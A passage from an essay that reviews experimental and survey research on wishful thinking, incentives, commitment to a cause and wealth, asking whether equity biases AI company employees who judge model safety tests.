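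The strongest evidence on stakes comes from *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024), which reports five experiments with 1,714 people. Participants looked at an image, such as a set of tilted stripes, and reported which of two patterns they had seen. One pattern meant that they might get an electric shock or lose money. Their answers had no effect on whether this happened, and they could earn a bonus for being right. Across the first four experiments, participants correctly identified 78.1 percent of the harmless patterns but 69.8 percent of the threatening ones. Engelmann and colleagues measure wishful thinking by this difference.

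In the second experiment, 221 people faced losses of either £0.10 or £5. They reported more anxiety about the larger loss, averaging 4.15 on a five-point scale compared with 3.39 for the smaller one. Wishful thinking averaged about 17 percentage points. The larger loss raised it by only about 2.7 points, far less than the fifty-fold increase expected if the bias were proportional to the money. The increase was not statistically significant, and the margin of error runs from a slight decrease to an increase of about 6 points.

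But the experiment varied the starting sum along with the loss. Participants started with £25 when they could lose £5 at a time, and with £0.50 when they could lose £0.10, so each loss was a fifth of the starting sum. If people react more to the share they lose than to the amount, the two conditions were about equally threatening. An AI employee who stands to lose half of a $20 million fortune might then be as biased as one who stands to lose half of $200,000.

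Wishful thinking also depended on whether people thought of the money as already theirs. In the fifth experiment, 600 people had the same possible earnings, but half began with £16 and lost £0.50 each time an unfavorable pattern appeared, while the others began with nothing and gained £0.50 each time a favorable one appeared. Those facing losses showed about 14 points of wishful thinking. Those hoping for gains leaned about 5 points toward pessimism, perhaps because reporting the unfavorable pattern partly insured them against seeing it. Employees who count their shares as part of their wealth are more like the people facing losses, while recent recruits whose equity hasn't vested might be more like those hoping for gains.

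In each of the first four experiments, harder patterns produced more bias. Larger rewards for accuracy made people respond more slowly and report concentrating harder, but reduced bias only where effort could improve the evidence. In one task, participants had to say whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, and had time to count them. People who sometimes counted became less biased when the reward rose from £0.05 to £10. The few who always counted were right 88 percent of the time and showed little wishful thinking. This suggests that clearer safety tests would reduce bias in people who evaluate AI, whether or not they are rich.

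Participants also differed in stable ways that the averages don't show. Those who showed strong wishful thinking in one half of the trials tended to show it in the other half too, and some consistently leaned toward pessimism. Thomas could therefore be less prone to bias than most people.

### Advisers who know about their commission

Experiments on financial advice are a closer parallel, because an evaluator's conclusions matter mostly to other people. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client, and paid them a commission for recommending a particular one. Advisers were more likely to recommend that investment if they learned about the commission before assessing the two investments than if they learned about it afterward. According to RIA Intel's *Advisor ethics can resemble a house of mirrors*, there were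 more than 2,000 participants.

The commission was the same in both cases, and advisers willing to cheat a client knowingly could do so whether they learned of it before or after assessing the investments. The difference suggests that advisers who knew about the commission early let it influence their assessment, and could then recommend the investment that paid them while still thinking of themselves as honest.

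Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, studied the same problem with 9,323 advisers. One product had a 60 percent chance of paying the client $2. The other had either an 80 or a 40 percent chance, and advisers saw one random draw from it to help them judge which. They earned a commission of 15 cents for recommending a particular product. Recommending that product when the draw favored the other would cost a client who took the advice between 13 and 20 cents on average.

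Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let advisers choose whether to see the clue or the commission first. Forty-one percent were willing to pay to see the commission first, and 30 percent were willing to pay to see the clue first. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, those who chose to see the commission first recommended the product that paid it about 20 percentage points more often than those who chose the clue first, when the clue and the commission conflicted. The gap disappeared among advisers who did not get the order they wanted, so a tendency for more selfish people to choose the commission first does not fully explain it.

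A further experiment varied the size of the gains. When advisers had less to gain, only 13 percent chose to see the commission first. When they had more to gain than in the main experiment, this share did not rise in the same way. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia suggest that advisers feel less moral conflict as the incentive grows. The share measures advisers' willingness to deceive themselves rather than the resulting bias, but it also levels off as the money grows.

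AI company employees can't put off learning about their incentive, because they know before any test begins that a reassuring result would be better for their shares. An outside evaluator with no stake in the company could at least start without that knowledge.

### Larger rewards for lying

Many experiments on money and honesty measure deliberate lying. In a typical cheating game, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and earns more for reporting a higher one. Researchers can't tell whether any particular person lied, but they can compare a group's reports with what chance would produce.

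*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and they remained about as honest when the rewards were 500 times larger. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) analyzed 565 experiments and found that reward size did affect dishonesty, although the effect differed somewhat between games. It also found signs of publication bias. Together, the reviews suggest that larger rewards have a modest effect on lying that depends on the game.

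A large field experiment found that more money can even make people more honest. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at hotels, banks, post offices and other institutions in 40 countries. About 40 percent of employees who received a wallet with no money contacted its owner, compared with 51 percent of those whose wallet held about $13. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where some wallets held about $94, the reporting rate was 46 percent with no money, 61 percent with $13 and 72 percent with $94.

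Cohn and colleagues explain this partly by people's concern for the owner and partly by their reluctance to see themselves as thieves, which would be stronger if they kept more money. A similar reluctance might stop an AI employee from burying a test result they know is damning, and a larger fortune at stake could make burying it feel more corrupt. But this reluctance protects judgment only if people can see that they are doing wrong, and someone who interprets an ambiguous result favorably may not realize it.

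### A month's income for the right answer

The sums in most of these experiments are tiny compared with AI equity. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2020) tested much larger ones by giving 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that commonly mislead people, such as questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. Some students could earn more than a month's income, 100 times the usual laboratory payment. They spent about 40 percent longer on the problems than students with smaller incentives, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

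The students had no financial reason to prefer one answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a very large interest in a particular conclusion would distort judgment. But it is relevant to the view in the Carlsmith thread that equity shouldn't sway anyone when human survival is at stake. An AI employee's interest in surviving is like a very large reward for accuracy. The Nairobi results suggest that such a reward would make the employee think longer about a safety test but not necessarily judge it much better.

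### What a weak response to stakes would mean for AI staff

If bias depends more on having an interest than on its size, wealth offers little protection. Selling most of their company stock would greatly reduce the invented researcher's bias if bias were proportional to the stake, but might barely reduce it if small stakes bias people nearly as much as large ones. The researcher might have to sell everything, and even then would still work for the company. Having enough outside wealth to make their stake as small a share of it as the analyst's wouldn't help much either, if the analyst's bonus is already enough to cause bias.

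The same evidence weakens the critics' argument. If a £5 loss biases people only slightly more than a £0.10 loss, equity worth tens of millions of dollars may bias Anthropic employees far less than one would expect from its size. Founders and early employees are not necessarily the most biased people at a company just because they own the most stock, though any bias they have would matter more because they have more influence.

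Even if bias responds only weakly to stakes, the effect could add up between laboratory payments and AI equity because the range is so wide. Suppose that the 2.7-point increase found by Engelmann and colleagues was real, and that each further fifty-fold increase in the loss added another 2.7 points. A £7 million loss is 1.4 million times a £5 loss, so it would add roughly 10 points to a bias of about 18. This extrapolation is very rough, because losing millions, unlike losing £5, could make someone lose their house or give up their retirement plans.

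These experiments also didn't compare rich participants with poor ones, so they don't show whether a millionaire is less biased than a student when both have the same amount at stake. Testing that would require recruiting people who are already rich, because researchers can't assign wealth to participants the way they assign stakes.

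## Whether serving a cause protects judgment

The students and online workers in those experiments were not serving a cause. Someone who joined an AI company to prevent a catastrophe might react differently to the same financial interest. Good evidence shows that people make sacrifices for causes, but most of it concerns the jobs they take or the bribes they refuse. The evidence closest to professional judgment suggests that commitment can also cause bias.

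### Taking less pay for valued work

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers and compared the offers each person received. Firms that let their scientists publish offered about 25 percent less on average. Comparing pay between scientists could have hidden this difference, because the most able scientists may get both higher salaries and more freedom.

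Workers may also accept lower pay from an employer that does good. *Social responsibility messages and worker wage requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports field experiments on two online labor marketplaces, one with a fictitious company and one with a real start-up. Prospective workers required less pay after learning about the employer's social responsibility. *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, a field experiment with more than 1,100 job seekers, found that advertising a job as socially oriented also affects who applies. But *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning* (Cassar and Meier, 2018) cites evidence that not everyone cares about having a meaningful job.

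These studies show that many people value something besides money when they choose a job, but not that those people interpret evidence more accurately. A biologist who accepts 25 percent less pay in order to publish may still read an ambiguous result as support for their own theory.

Lower pay is also little evidence of commitment for most people at frontier AI companies today, because few of them had to accept it. An early recruit who turned down a safer and better-paid job gave some evidence of commitment, as did the few employees who later gave up equity. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2026 may have come for the mission, the money or both, and their choice of job doesn't show which.

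### Refusing money for a sacred value

Some people treat a value as sacred, meaning they refuse to trade it for any amount of material gain. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how such people react to money. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. Everyone opposed the compromises these deals required, but only some ruled them out regardless of the benefit to their people. Among settlers, 46 percent took this view of giving up land.

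One group of settlers considered a deal in which Israel would withdraw from 99 percent of the West Bank. Another considered the same deal with a payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. The money softened opposition among settlers who didn't regard the land as sacred, but increased anger and support for violent resistance among those who did. The Palestinian students showed the same pattern, and the refugees who held the right of return sacred reacted like the settlers who held the land sacred. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side, such as Palestinians giving up their claimed right of return, reduced the outrage even though it added no material benefit.

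This is the best evidence that commitment can make money less persuasive. An employee who regards protecting humanity as sacred would probably be insulted by an offer of $1 million to hide a dangerous test result, and a larger offer might only make them angrier. Equity is different because employees receive it as ordinary pay, often years before the test, and nobody asks for a favorable judgment in return.

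Ginges and colleagues measured how people reacted to proposed deals, not how they interpreted ambiguous evidence. Someone can consider humanity's survival beyond price and still too easily dismiss a worrying test result as a product of how the test was set up. They would never feel they were trading that value for money.

### Cheating when someone else gains

Caring about other people can also make dishonesty easier. In *Cheating more when the spoils are split* (Wiltermuth, 2011), 262 people tried to unscramble nine words online and reported which ones they had solved. They earned money for a word only if they had also solved all the words before it. The third word was "taguan," a flying squirrel, which none of the 30 people in a pretest had solved. Anyone who claimed to have solved it was probably lying, and the lie let them collect money for the easier words that followed.

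Wiltermuth varied who received the money:

| Payment for each word | Share who claimed the third word |
|---|---|
| $1 to the participant | 27% |
| $2 to the participant | 22% |
| $1 to the participant and $1 to a friend | 43% |
| $1 to the participant and $1 to a stranger | 37% |
| $2 to a stranger | 16% |

Generosity alone doesn't explain the result, because people lied least when only a stranger gained. They lied most when they and someone else both gained, although on average they said they would rather have an extra dollar themselves than give it to a friend. Wiltermuth argues that cheating seems less greedy and less wrong when someone else also benefits, which makes it easier to pursue one's own gain. In another experiment, 44 percent claimed the word when a third of the money went to a stranger, compared with 29 percent when they kept it all.

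The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. Both comparisons between sharing with a stranger and keeping everything barely reached statistical significance, and nobody could gain more than about $12 by lying about the third word. The explanation also draws on Mazar, Amir and Ariely's influential theory that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. In 2018, a multi-laboratory replication failed to reproduce the theory's best-known experiment, in which recalling the Ten Commandments reduced cheating.

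An experiment with a real charity is less convincing still. In *Drawing the line somewhere* (Lewis, Bardis and colleagues, 2012), 94 students rolled a die under a cup and reported the number, which determined a donation of 10p to 60p to Cancer Research UK. More than 24 percent reported a six, compared with the 17 percent expected if everyone was honest. Lewis and colleagues estimated that 9 percent had lied about rolling a six, compared with 2.5 percent in an earlier study in which people rolled for their own gain.

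Because the experiment had only 94 students, the margin of error on the 9 percent is about ten points in either direction. It also had no group of its own that rolled for personal gain. People in the earlier study could earn up to $6, and Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that lying for such small sums may have felt more acceptable.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 experimental conditions in which groups could lie to earn more. On average, the 10,923 participants took a little over a third of the extra money they could have gained by lying. In the most common task, two partners rolled dice in private and earned money only if they reported the same number. Honest partners would both report a six in about 3 percent of rounds, but partners who stood to gain equally did so in 28 percent.

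Partners also influenced each other. When the first partner reported a six every time, 68 percent of second partners claimed a match every time, compared with 26 percent otherwise. Shared rewards and social pressure worked together in these experiments, whereas Drake Thomas treated social pressure and equity as separate influences.

Leib and colleagues also found that groups lied less when the lie took money from other participants or from a charity. Averaged over all the tasks, the reduction was about 18 percentage points of the possible gain. But it was clear only when group members reported at the same time, and did not appear when they made a single joint decision or reported in turn.

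Dishonesty research has had serious problems with its data. Journals have retracted several papers by Francesca Gino, a prominent researcher in the field, over suspected manipulation, which she denies committing. *Collaborative Dishonesty* drew 762 of its participants from two papers she co-wrote, but its analysis of harm to others includes neither. Its averages also need caution because they combine very different tasks, from dice games to keeping extra change in a restaurant. The research blog Data Colada criticized an earlier review for this in *Meaningless Means #3* (2023), arguing that such averages often mean little.

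The effect of commitment seems to depend on what people are committed to. *Committed (dis)honesty* (2024) pooled 121 articles covering 91,683 participants and found no overall effect of commitment on dishonesty. Feeling committed to another person or a group made people slightly less honest, by 0.17 standard deviations, while an oath or pledge to be honest made them more honest, by 0.27. The review detected some publication bias. The seven preregistered studies in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues, 2023) also found that oaths reduced dishonesty, but found no effect of commitment to another person.

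Some oaths work better than others. In a later study of many oaths, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) found that neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which would work best. Still, this evidence favors a distinction usually missing from the mission argument. An employee may be devoted to making AI go well, to the company trying to do it, or to reporting what a test found, and only the last resembles the commitment that made people more honest.

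### Good deeds as a license

Moral licensing is the idea that doing good makes people feel entitled to behave worse afterward. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) tested whether an employer's good works could have this effect. They set up a firm and hired more than 1,500 people, some of whom learned that the firm gave to charity. The giving increased the number of workers who shirked their main duties by 24 percent. An earlier working paper version had reported a 20 percent increase among more than 3,000 workers.

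This result suggests that an employer's good cause does not automatically make its staff conscientious. But the workers' shirking hurt the firm, whereas an AI company employee swayed by equity would be judging in the firm's favor. The workers had also taken a short job without choosing it for the cause, so employees who joined a company because of its mission might react differently.

Other research is more favorable to company values. Burbano and Chiles point out that workers may identify more closely with a responsible employer, or feel worse about cheating it. In their experiment in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (2021), a statement of ethical and social values made workers feel that they shared the firm's values, but only when the firm did not also threaten to monitor them. Monitoring reduced their trust in the employer. Close supervision at an AI company may similarly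 weaken the influence of its mission.

The evidence for moral licensing in general is disputed. A 2015 meta-analysis by Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. When Kuper and Bott (2019) reanalyzed the studies to allow for publication bias, one method reduced the estimate to 0.18 and another to about zero. *High stakes* reports more recent support from a large online experiment, in which people who resisted cheating for a large sum later gave a smaller share of their earnings to charity than people who had resisted cheating for a small one. An employee who had already made a sacrifice for safety might likewise feel less obliged to make another, though giving less to charity is very different from misjudging a model.

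Reminders of sacrifice may have a similar effect on professionals. Sah and Loewenstein (2010) surveyed 301 American doctors in specialist training about gifts from drug companies. In the control group, 22 percent found such gifts acceptable. This was 48 percent among doctors who were first asked about the sacrifices they had made to enter medicine, and 60 percent among those who also read that low pay and debt might justify accepting gifts.

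The difference is much larger than in most experiments on licensing, and the participants were themselves doctors. But the survey measured what doctors said about gifts, not whether they accepted any or prescribed differently afterward. It also reminded them of hardship rather than of their duty to patients. Many AI employees can point to similar hardships, such as long hours or leaving a secure career. Remembering what they gave up might make them feel they deserve their equity, which may make them less inclined to ask how it affects them.

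### Researchers who favor a therapy

A belief can bias people's judgment even if it doesn't make them feel entitled to misbehave. Psychotherapy trials provide unusually direct evidence of this because the researchers who run them often prefer one of the treatments they are comparing. They may have developed it, trained in it or defended it for years. Other researchers can estimate this preference, called researcher allegiance, from a team's earlier publications or its descriptions of each therapy.

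Luborsky and colleagues (1999) rated researchers' allegiance in 29 comparisons of therapies and found a correlation of 0.85 between allegiance and the results. With a correlation that high, someone who knew which therapy the researchers favored could usually guess which would do better. Later estimates are much lower. Munder and colleagues (2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26, which means allegiance accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in results. They also found a larger correlation in meta-analyses by people who already believed in allegiance bias.

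The correlation doesn't prove that allegiance caused the results. As Leykin and DeRubeis (2009) argued, researchers may come to favor a therapy because it works, in which case good therapies would attract allegiance and also do well in trials. A team may also deliver its preferred therapy more skillfully because its members know it better. But an earlier meta-analysis by Munder and colleagues (2011) found a stronger correlation in trials with weaker methods, as one would expect if weaker designs let allegiance influence the results more.

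Many of these researchers presumably wanted to help patients, and recommending an inferior treatment would harm them. Their commitment therefore gave them a strong reason to be right, much as an AI employee's commitment does. The researchers' commitment does not seem to have prevented the bias, and their belief that their own therapy would help patients may have contributed to it.

The developer of a successful therapy can gain professional standing and earn money from books and training courses, so allegiance to a therapy isn't purely a matter of belief. This makes the psychotherapy evidence a weaker test of commitment alone, but closer to the situation at AI companies, where employees who believe in an approach often profit if it succeeds.

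### Whether a belief is a conflict of interest

Medical researchers disagree about whether to treat such beliefs as conflicts of interest. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy (2016) argue that the term should be reserved for money and similar ties. A researcher can turn down a consulting fee, but nobody can do research without beliefs, training and past experience. If these counted, everyone would have a conflict, and institutions could overlook the financial ties they can remove. They might also exclude people from committees because of their perspectives. Bero and Grundy would deal with beliefs in other ways, such as including people with different views on committees.

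Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2018), in *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, reply that financial and non-financial interests have no meaningful conceptual difference and few practical ones. Either can distort a judgment that patients rely on. They are also hard to separate, because a researcher whose theory succeeds may gain prestige, grants and paid work along with the satisfaction of being right. There is little evidence about non-financial interests partly because researchers have seldom studied them.

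The allegiance studies suggest that Wiersma and colleagues are right about the effect on judgment, but Bero and Grundy have the stronger case on remedies. A company can pay an evaluator in cash instead of equity, as Adam Scholl proposed, but it can't make them stop believing in the company. Their continued belief doesn't justify leaving the equity in place as well.

The usual remedy for bias from beliefs, which is to include people who disagree, is also harder to apply inside an AI company. Rival psychotherapies have their own advocates, so the advocates' errors can partly cancel across the literature, and a trial can include investigators from both camps. Employees of one AI company tend to believe that it should exist and that its strategy is roughly right. Adding more of them to a safety review would not balance it, because they would tend to err in the same direction. The review would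 have to include people who doubt that the company is good for the world, and such people seldom work there.

### When the mission and the money agree

Commitment to the mission can't counteract the financial incentive for an employee who thinks the world is safer with their company in the lead, because both favor the same choice. That employee expects commercial success to pay for safety research, attract good people and give the company influence over governments and rivals. A delay would threaten all of this as well as the share price. An employee who has pledged equity to charity also has a charitable reason to want the same outcome.

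Guy Mayraz's formula for wishful thinking shows how financial interest and commitment to the mission combine. Under the formula, the hypothetical researcher with $18 million of company stock estimated a 12 percent chance of danger where neutral evidence implied 20 percent. If the researcher also believes that a dangerous model would set back the mission, and minds this as much as losing the money, the two stakes add together and the estimate falls to 7 percent.

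Now suppose the researcher fears a race between AI companies and thinks a finding of danger would help slow it. If they care about slowing the race as much as they care about the money, the two stakes cancel and their estimate returns to 20 percent. If they care twice as much, it rises to 31 percent and they exaggerate the danger. The formula is a simplification, and nobody has measured these quantities in AI staff. But it implies that commitment offsets the influence of the stock only in people who would in some way welcome bad news about the AI model.

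Most people who want AI to go well hope that a model is safe because they care what happens if it isn't, and they would hope so even if they owned no shares. Their commitment also gives them a reason to be accurate, but in laboratory experiments, rewards for accuracy did little to reduce wishful thinking unless extra effort could improve the evidence.

A good cause may also stop people from questioning their motives for a choice that benefits them, as sharing the money seemed to do in Wiltermuth's experiment. An employee who argued for a release only because it would make them rich would probably notice that motive. If the release would also keep a safety-minded company at the front, the employee has a respectable reason to give and may sincerely believe it is their only one.

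Commitment to a mission can still counteract bias from equity when the employee's goal does not depend on the company's success. Someone who would be just as pleased to see a rival or a government make AI safe has only money to lose if their employer falls behind. Joe Carlsmith was partly in this position when he joined Anthropic, because he accepted that the company might one day have to drop out of the race. But he also thought the company was good for the world, and that view could become more favorable the longer he worked there.

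When harm to other people is clear, employees' commitment to the mission should also conflict with their financial interest. Leib suggests drawing attention to the damage that lies cause, because groups behave more honestly when they believe that others will suffer. The equivalent at an AI company would be a test result that points to identifiable victims, such as a finding that a model reliably helps a novice build a weapon. Few committed employees would knowingly conceal that. They would have much less to react to in a result that slightly raises the estimated chance of a future catastrophe, even if the expected harm is greater.

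A company could make more decisions clear-cut by writing down, before a test, which results would stop a release. An employee committed to following that rule could then believe that the company's success is good for humanity and still report that the model had failed. To override the result, someone would have to argue openly for breaking the rule, and colleagues who also own stock would have to accept the argument.

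## Surveys and field tests of rich people

Few participants in the laboratory experiments were rich. Researchers who have studied rich people have mostly measured how happy they are, or how honest and generous they are with small sums. The happiness research matters because the saturation argument often assumes that money stops improving people's lives once they have enough.

### Whether happiness levels off

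The best-known figure for "enough" is $75,000 a year. It comes from a 2010 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. Gallup asked whether people had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry or sadness during much of the previous day. Average emotional well-being rose with household income up to the $60,000 to $90,000 bracket and then leveled off. The $75,000 figure is the middle of that bracket. People's overall ratings of their lives, however, kept rising with income.

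In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth found no plateau in daily emotions either. He prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones to rate how they felt at that moment, typically three times a day for several weeks. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below.

The two sides then reanalyzed the phone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They found that happiness stopped rising at about $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people. For most others it kept rising, and among the happiest 30 percent it seemed to rise faster above $100,000 than below. The paper attributes the earlier result to Gallup's yes-or-no questions. Most people gave the happiest possible answers, so the survey could identify unhappy people but could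 not distinguish happy people from very happy ones.

Even the plateau among unhappy people is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that the reanalysis had taken the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, the evidence for any flattening was weak. If happiness did level off, it did so above $200,000, where there were few people to study.

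These studies compare people with different incomes, and people may earn more because they are happier. Lotteries are a better test because luck decides who gets the money. One study of 137 winners, whose prizes averaged about $200,000, found more mental stress in the year of the win and a small improvement in well-being after two years.

### Why an extra dollar can still be worth almost nothing

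Happiness that rises with the logarithm of income corresponds to γ = 1 in the utility formula. In the phone data, happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000, or 1.2 points per doubling of income. At that rate, an extra $10,000 a year would add about 0.3 points for someone earning $50,000, 0.04 points for someone earning $500,000, and less than 0.004 points for someone earning $5 million.

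Defenders of equity are therefore right that rich people hardly notice another $10,000, even though happiness keeps rising with income. But the same line relating happiness to income implies that losing 45 percent of an income lowers happiness by about one point at any level. If wealth works like income, the invented researcher would also lose about one point if a cautious decision reduced their fortune from $20 million to $11 million.

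An effect on happiness of one point on a 100-point scale is poor evidence that money can't influence someone's decisions. Killingsworth and colleagues stress that the relationship between income and happiness is weak, and note that in the Gallup data a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache. But the relationship is weak for ordinary earners too, and they still change jobs, work overtime and sometimes cheat for money.

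### Happiness among millionaires

The phone data included too few very rich people to draw conclusions about them. In 2024, Killingsworth compared the life satisfaction of those participants with that of millionaires from several countries and members of the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans. According to CBS News' *Yes, money can buy happiness*, people earning about $30,000 or less rated their lives at about 4 on a seven-point scale, and those earning about $500,000 rated theirs above 5. The wealthy groups averaged close to 6. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports that the gap in life satisfaction between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners.

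However, the comparison combines separate surveys, so part of the gap may come from differences in who took part and how. The evidence on the Forbes list is also limited, since it comes from a study of 49 people published in 1985.

Comparing millionaires within a single survey avoids this problem. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) analyzed two surveys that together covered more than 4,000 people in 17 countries. A research company had carried out both for a financial institution.

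| Net worth, 2012 survey | Life satisfaction (1–7) | Net worth, 2013 survey | Happiness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5–2.9 million | 5.79 | $1–1.9 million | 7.81 |
| $3–7.9 million | 5.81 | $2–4.9 million | 7.87 |
| $8–14.9 million | 5.97 | $5–9.9 million | 7.72 |
| $15 million or more | 5.84 | $10 million or more | 8.03 |

The richest respondents were slightly happier than the least rich. The difference was clearly significant only for people with $8 million to $14.9 million in the 2012 survey and for people with $10 million or more in the 2013 survey.

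These differences are smaller than the pattern at ordinary incomes would predict. In Killingsworth's figures, life satisfaction rises by roughly a quarter of a point each time income doubles. If wealth had the same effect, people with $8 million to $14.9 million should have been over half a point more satisfied than those with $1.5 million to $2.9 million, but the difference was 0.18 points. This is the best evidence for saturation in the happiness research, because it suggests that γ is above 1 among millionaires. The evidence is still weak, since people who already rate their lives near 6 out of 7 have little room to report an improvement.

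Donnelly and colleagues also found that people who had earned their wealth were slightly happier than people who had inherited or married into it. In the 2012 survey, those who named only inheritance or a spouse as sources of their wealth had an average happiness score of 5.66, compared with 5.88 for those who named neither. The surveys did not record how much money came from each source, and people who build fortunes may differ from heirs in other ways. One suggested explanation is that people value money more when they have worked for it. If that is right, AI staff may be more attached to their shares than an heir would be to a fortune of the same size.

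### How much more millionaires think they need

The 2013 survey also asked everyone who had rated their happiness below 10 how much more wealth would raise it by one point. About 37 percent said no increase would change their happiness. Another 48 percent chose a doubling or less, and 15 percent thought they would need five or ten times as much.

The answers hardly depended on how rich the person already was. Among people with $1 million to $1.9 million, 36 percent said that no increase would help and 49 percent chose a doubling or less. Among those with at least $10 million, the figures were 40 percent and 48 percent. A typical respondent with $1 million thought that becoming a point happier would take another $1 million or less, and one with $10 million thought it would take up to another $10 million. We would expect these answers if γ = 1.

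The survey asked people how much wealth they would need to be perfectly happy, but only if they had rated their happiness at 8 or below and thought more money could help. Just over half of those asked said they would need five or ten times their current wealth. Among those with at least $10 million, 41 percent gave one of these answers.

Some of the people who said that no increase would help may be like the saturated employees whom defenders of equity have in mind, although Donnelly and colleagues note that the answer could also mean that no realistic sum would be enough. But if wealth caused saturation, this answer should have been much more common among people with $10 million than among people with $1 million. The difference was small, which suggests that not wanting more money is mainly a trait some people have at any level of wealth. A company therefore couldn't identify such employees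 by how wealthy they are.

### Whether richer people behave worse

Some psychologists have argued that wealth makes people more selfish. They reason that people with little money have to rely on others and so pay more attention to others' needs, while richer people can ignore those needs. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) sets out this argument and then tests it.

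The most influential evidence for this came from Piff, Stancato and colleagues (2012), who reported seven studies in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*. In two, observers in California saw that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other cars at a junction and pedestrians at a crossing. In another, students led to feel high in rank took more candy from a jar meant for children. Higher-class participants were also more likely to lie to a job candidate in an imagined negotiation, and to exaggerate their total in a dice game with a $50 prize. In the other two studies, people said how they would behave in various situations.

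In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop note that the higher-class group was about twice as likely to make the selfish choice in the driving and candy studies. They add that rich drivers can more easily afford traffic fines, and that a car is an imprecise measure of its owner's wealth. In 2012, the psychologist Gregory Francis argued that seven successes in seven fairly small studies were suspicious, because some should have failed by chance even if the effect was real.

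Larger studies have not reproduced the results. *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status* (Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues, 2017) repeated the final study with more than 900 people. The original found that higher-class people were more willing to behave unethically, except when everyone had first listed the benefits of greed. In the replications, thinking about the benefits of greed generally made people more willing to behave unethically, but higher-class people were never more willing than others, and in one of the four samples they were less willing.

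*Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025) reports a repeat of the negotiation study, which originally had 108 participants, as part of a project with 33,536. Higher-class people were slightly less likely to lie in the United States, France and India, with no clear difference in Switzerland. The project also found no support for an earlier claim that richer people cheat for themselves while poorer people cheat for others.

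The project also found that higher-class people in the United States, France and India had a stronger sense of entitlement, while those in Switzerland had a weaker one. An employee who feels entitled to a fortune may be slow to ask how it affects their judgment.

These findings remove a reason to think that wealth makes people less honest, but they are little evidence that great wealth makes people more honest, because samples that resemble the general population contain few multimillionaires and the negotiation was hypothetical.

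### Misdelivered envelopes

Andreoni and colleagues tested real behavior among rich people. They selected 180 rich households in a Dutch city, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor ones, with about €27,000. They wore the mail company's uniform and put an envelope addressed to someone else in each mailbox. The envelope was semi-transparent, so the household could see a note from a grandfather to his grandson Joost and a gift of €5 or €20. Half the envelopes held a banknote. The others held a bank transfer card that only Joost could use, so keeping it brought no financial gain.

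| Contents | Rich households returning it | Poor households returning it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| Banknote | 77% | 28% |

The transfer card helps separate character from the temptation to keep money. Replacing it with cash reduced returns by 20 percentage points among poor households and by 9 points among rich ones. Both the drop among the rich and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance, so the result only weakly suggests that the same small sum tempted the rich less.

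But rich households were also far more likely to return the transfer card, which neither group could gain from keeping. Financial pressure could explain part of this gap. Poor households returned fewer envelopes with each week after payday, while rich households showed no such trend. After adjusting for this and for distance to a mailbox, rich households were still 31 percentage points more likely to return the card. The remaining gap might reflect wealth, education, social status or something else, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

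An earlier version of the paper, *Are the rich more selfish than the poor* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2017), drew a bolder conclusion. It used an economic model to adjust for financial stress and for how much each group needed the money. After these adjustments, the rich and the poor seemed to care equally about other people, which would mean that the rich behaved better only because they had more money. That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, and the 2021 paper doesn't repeat it.

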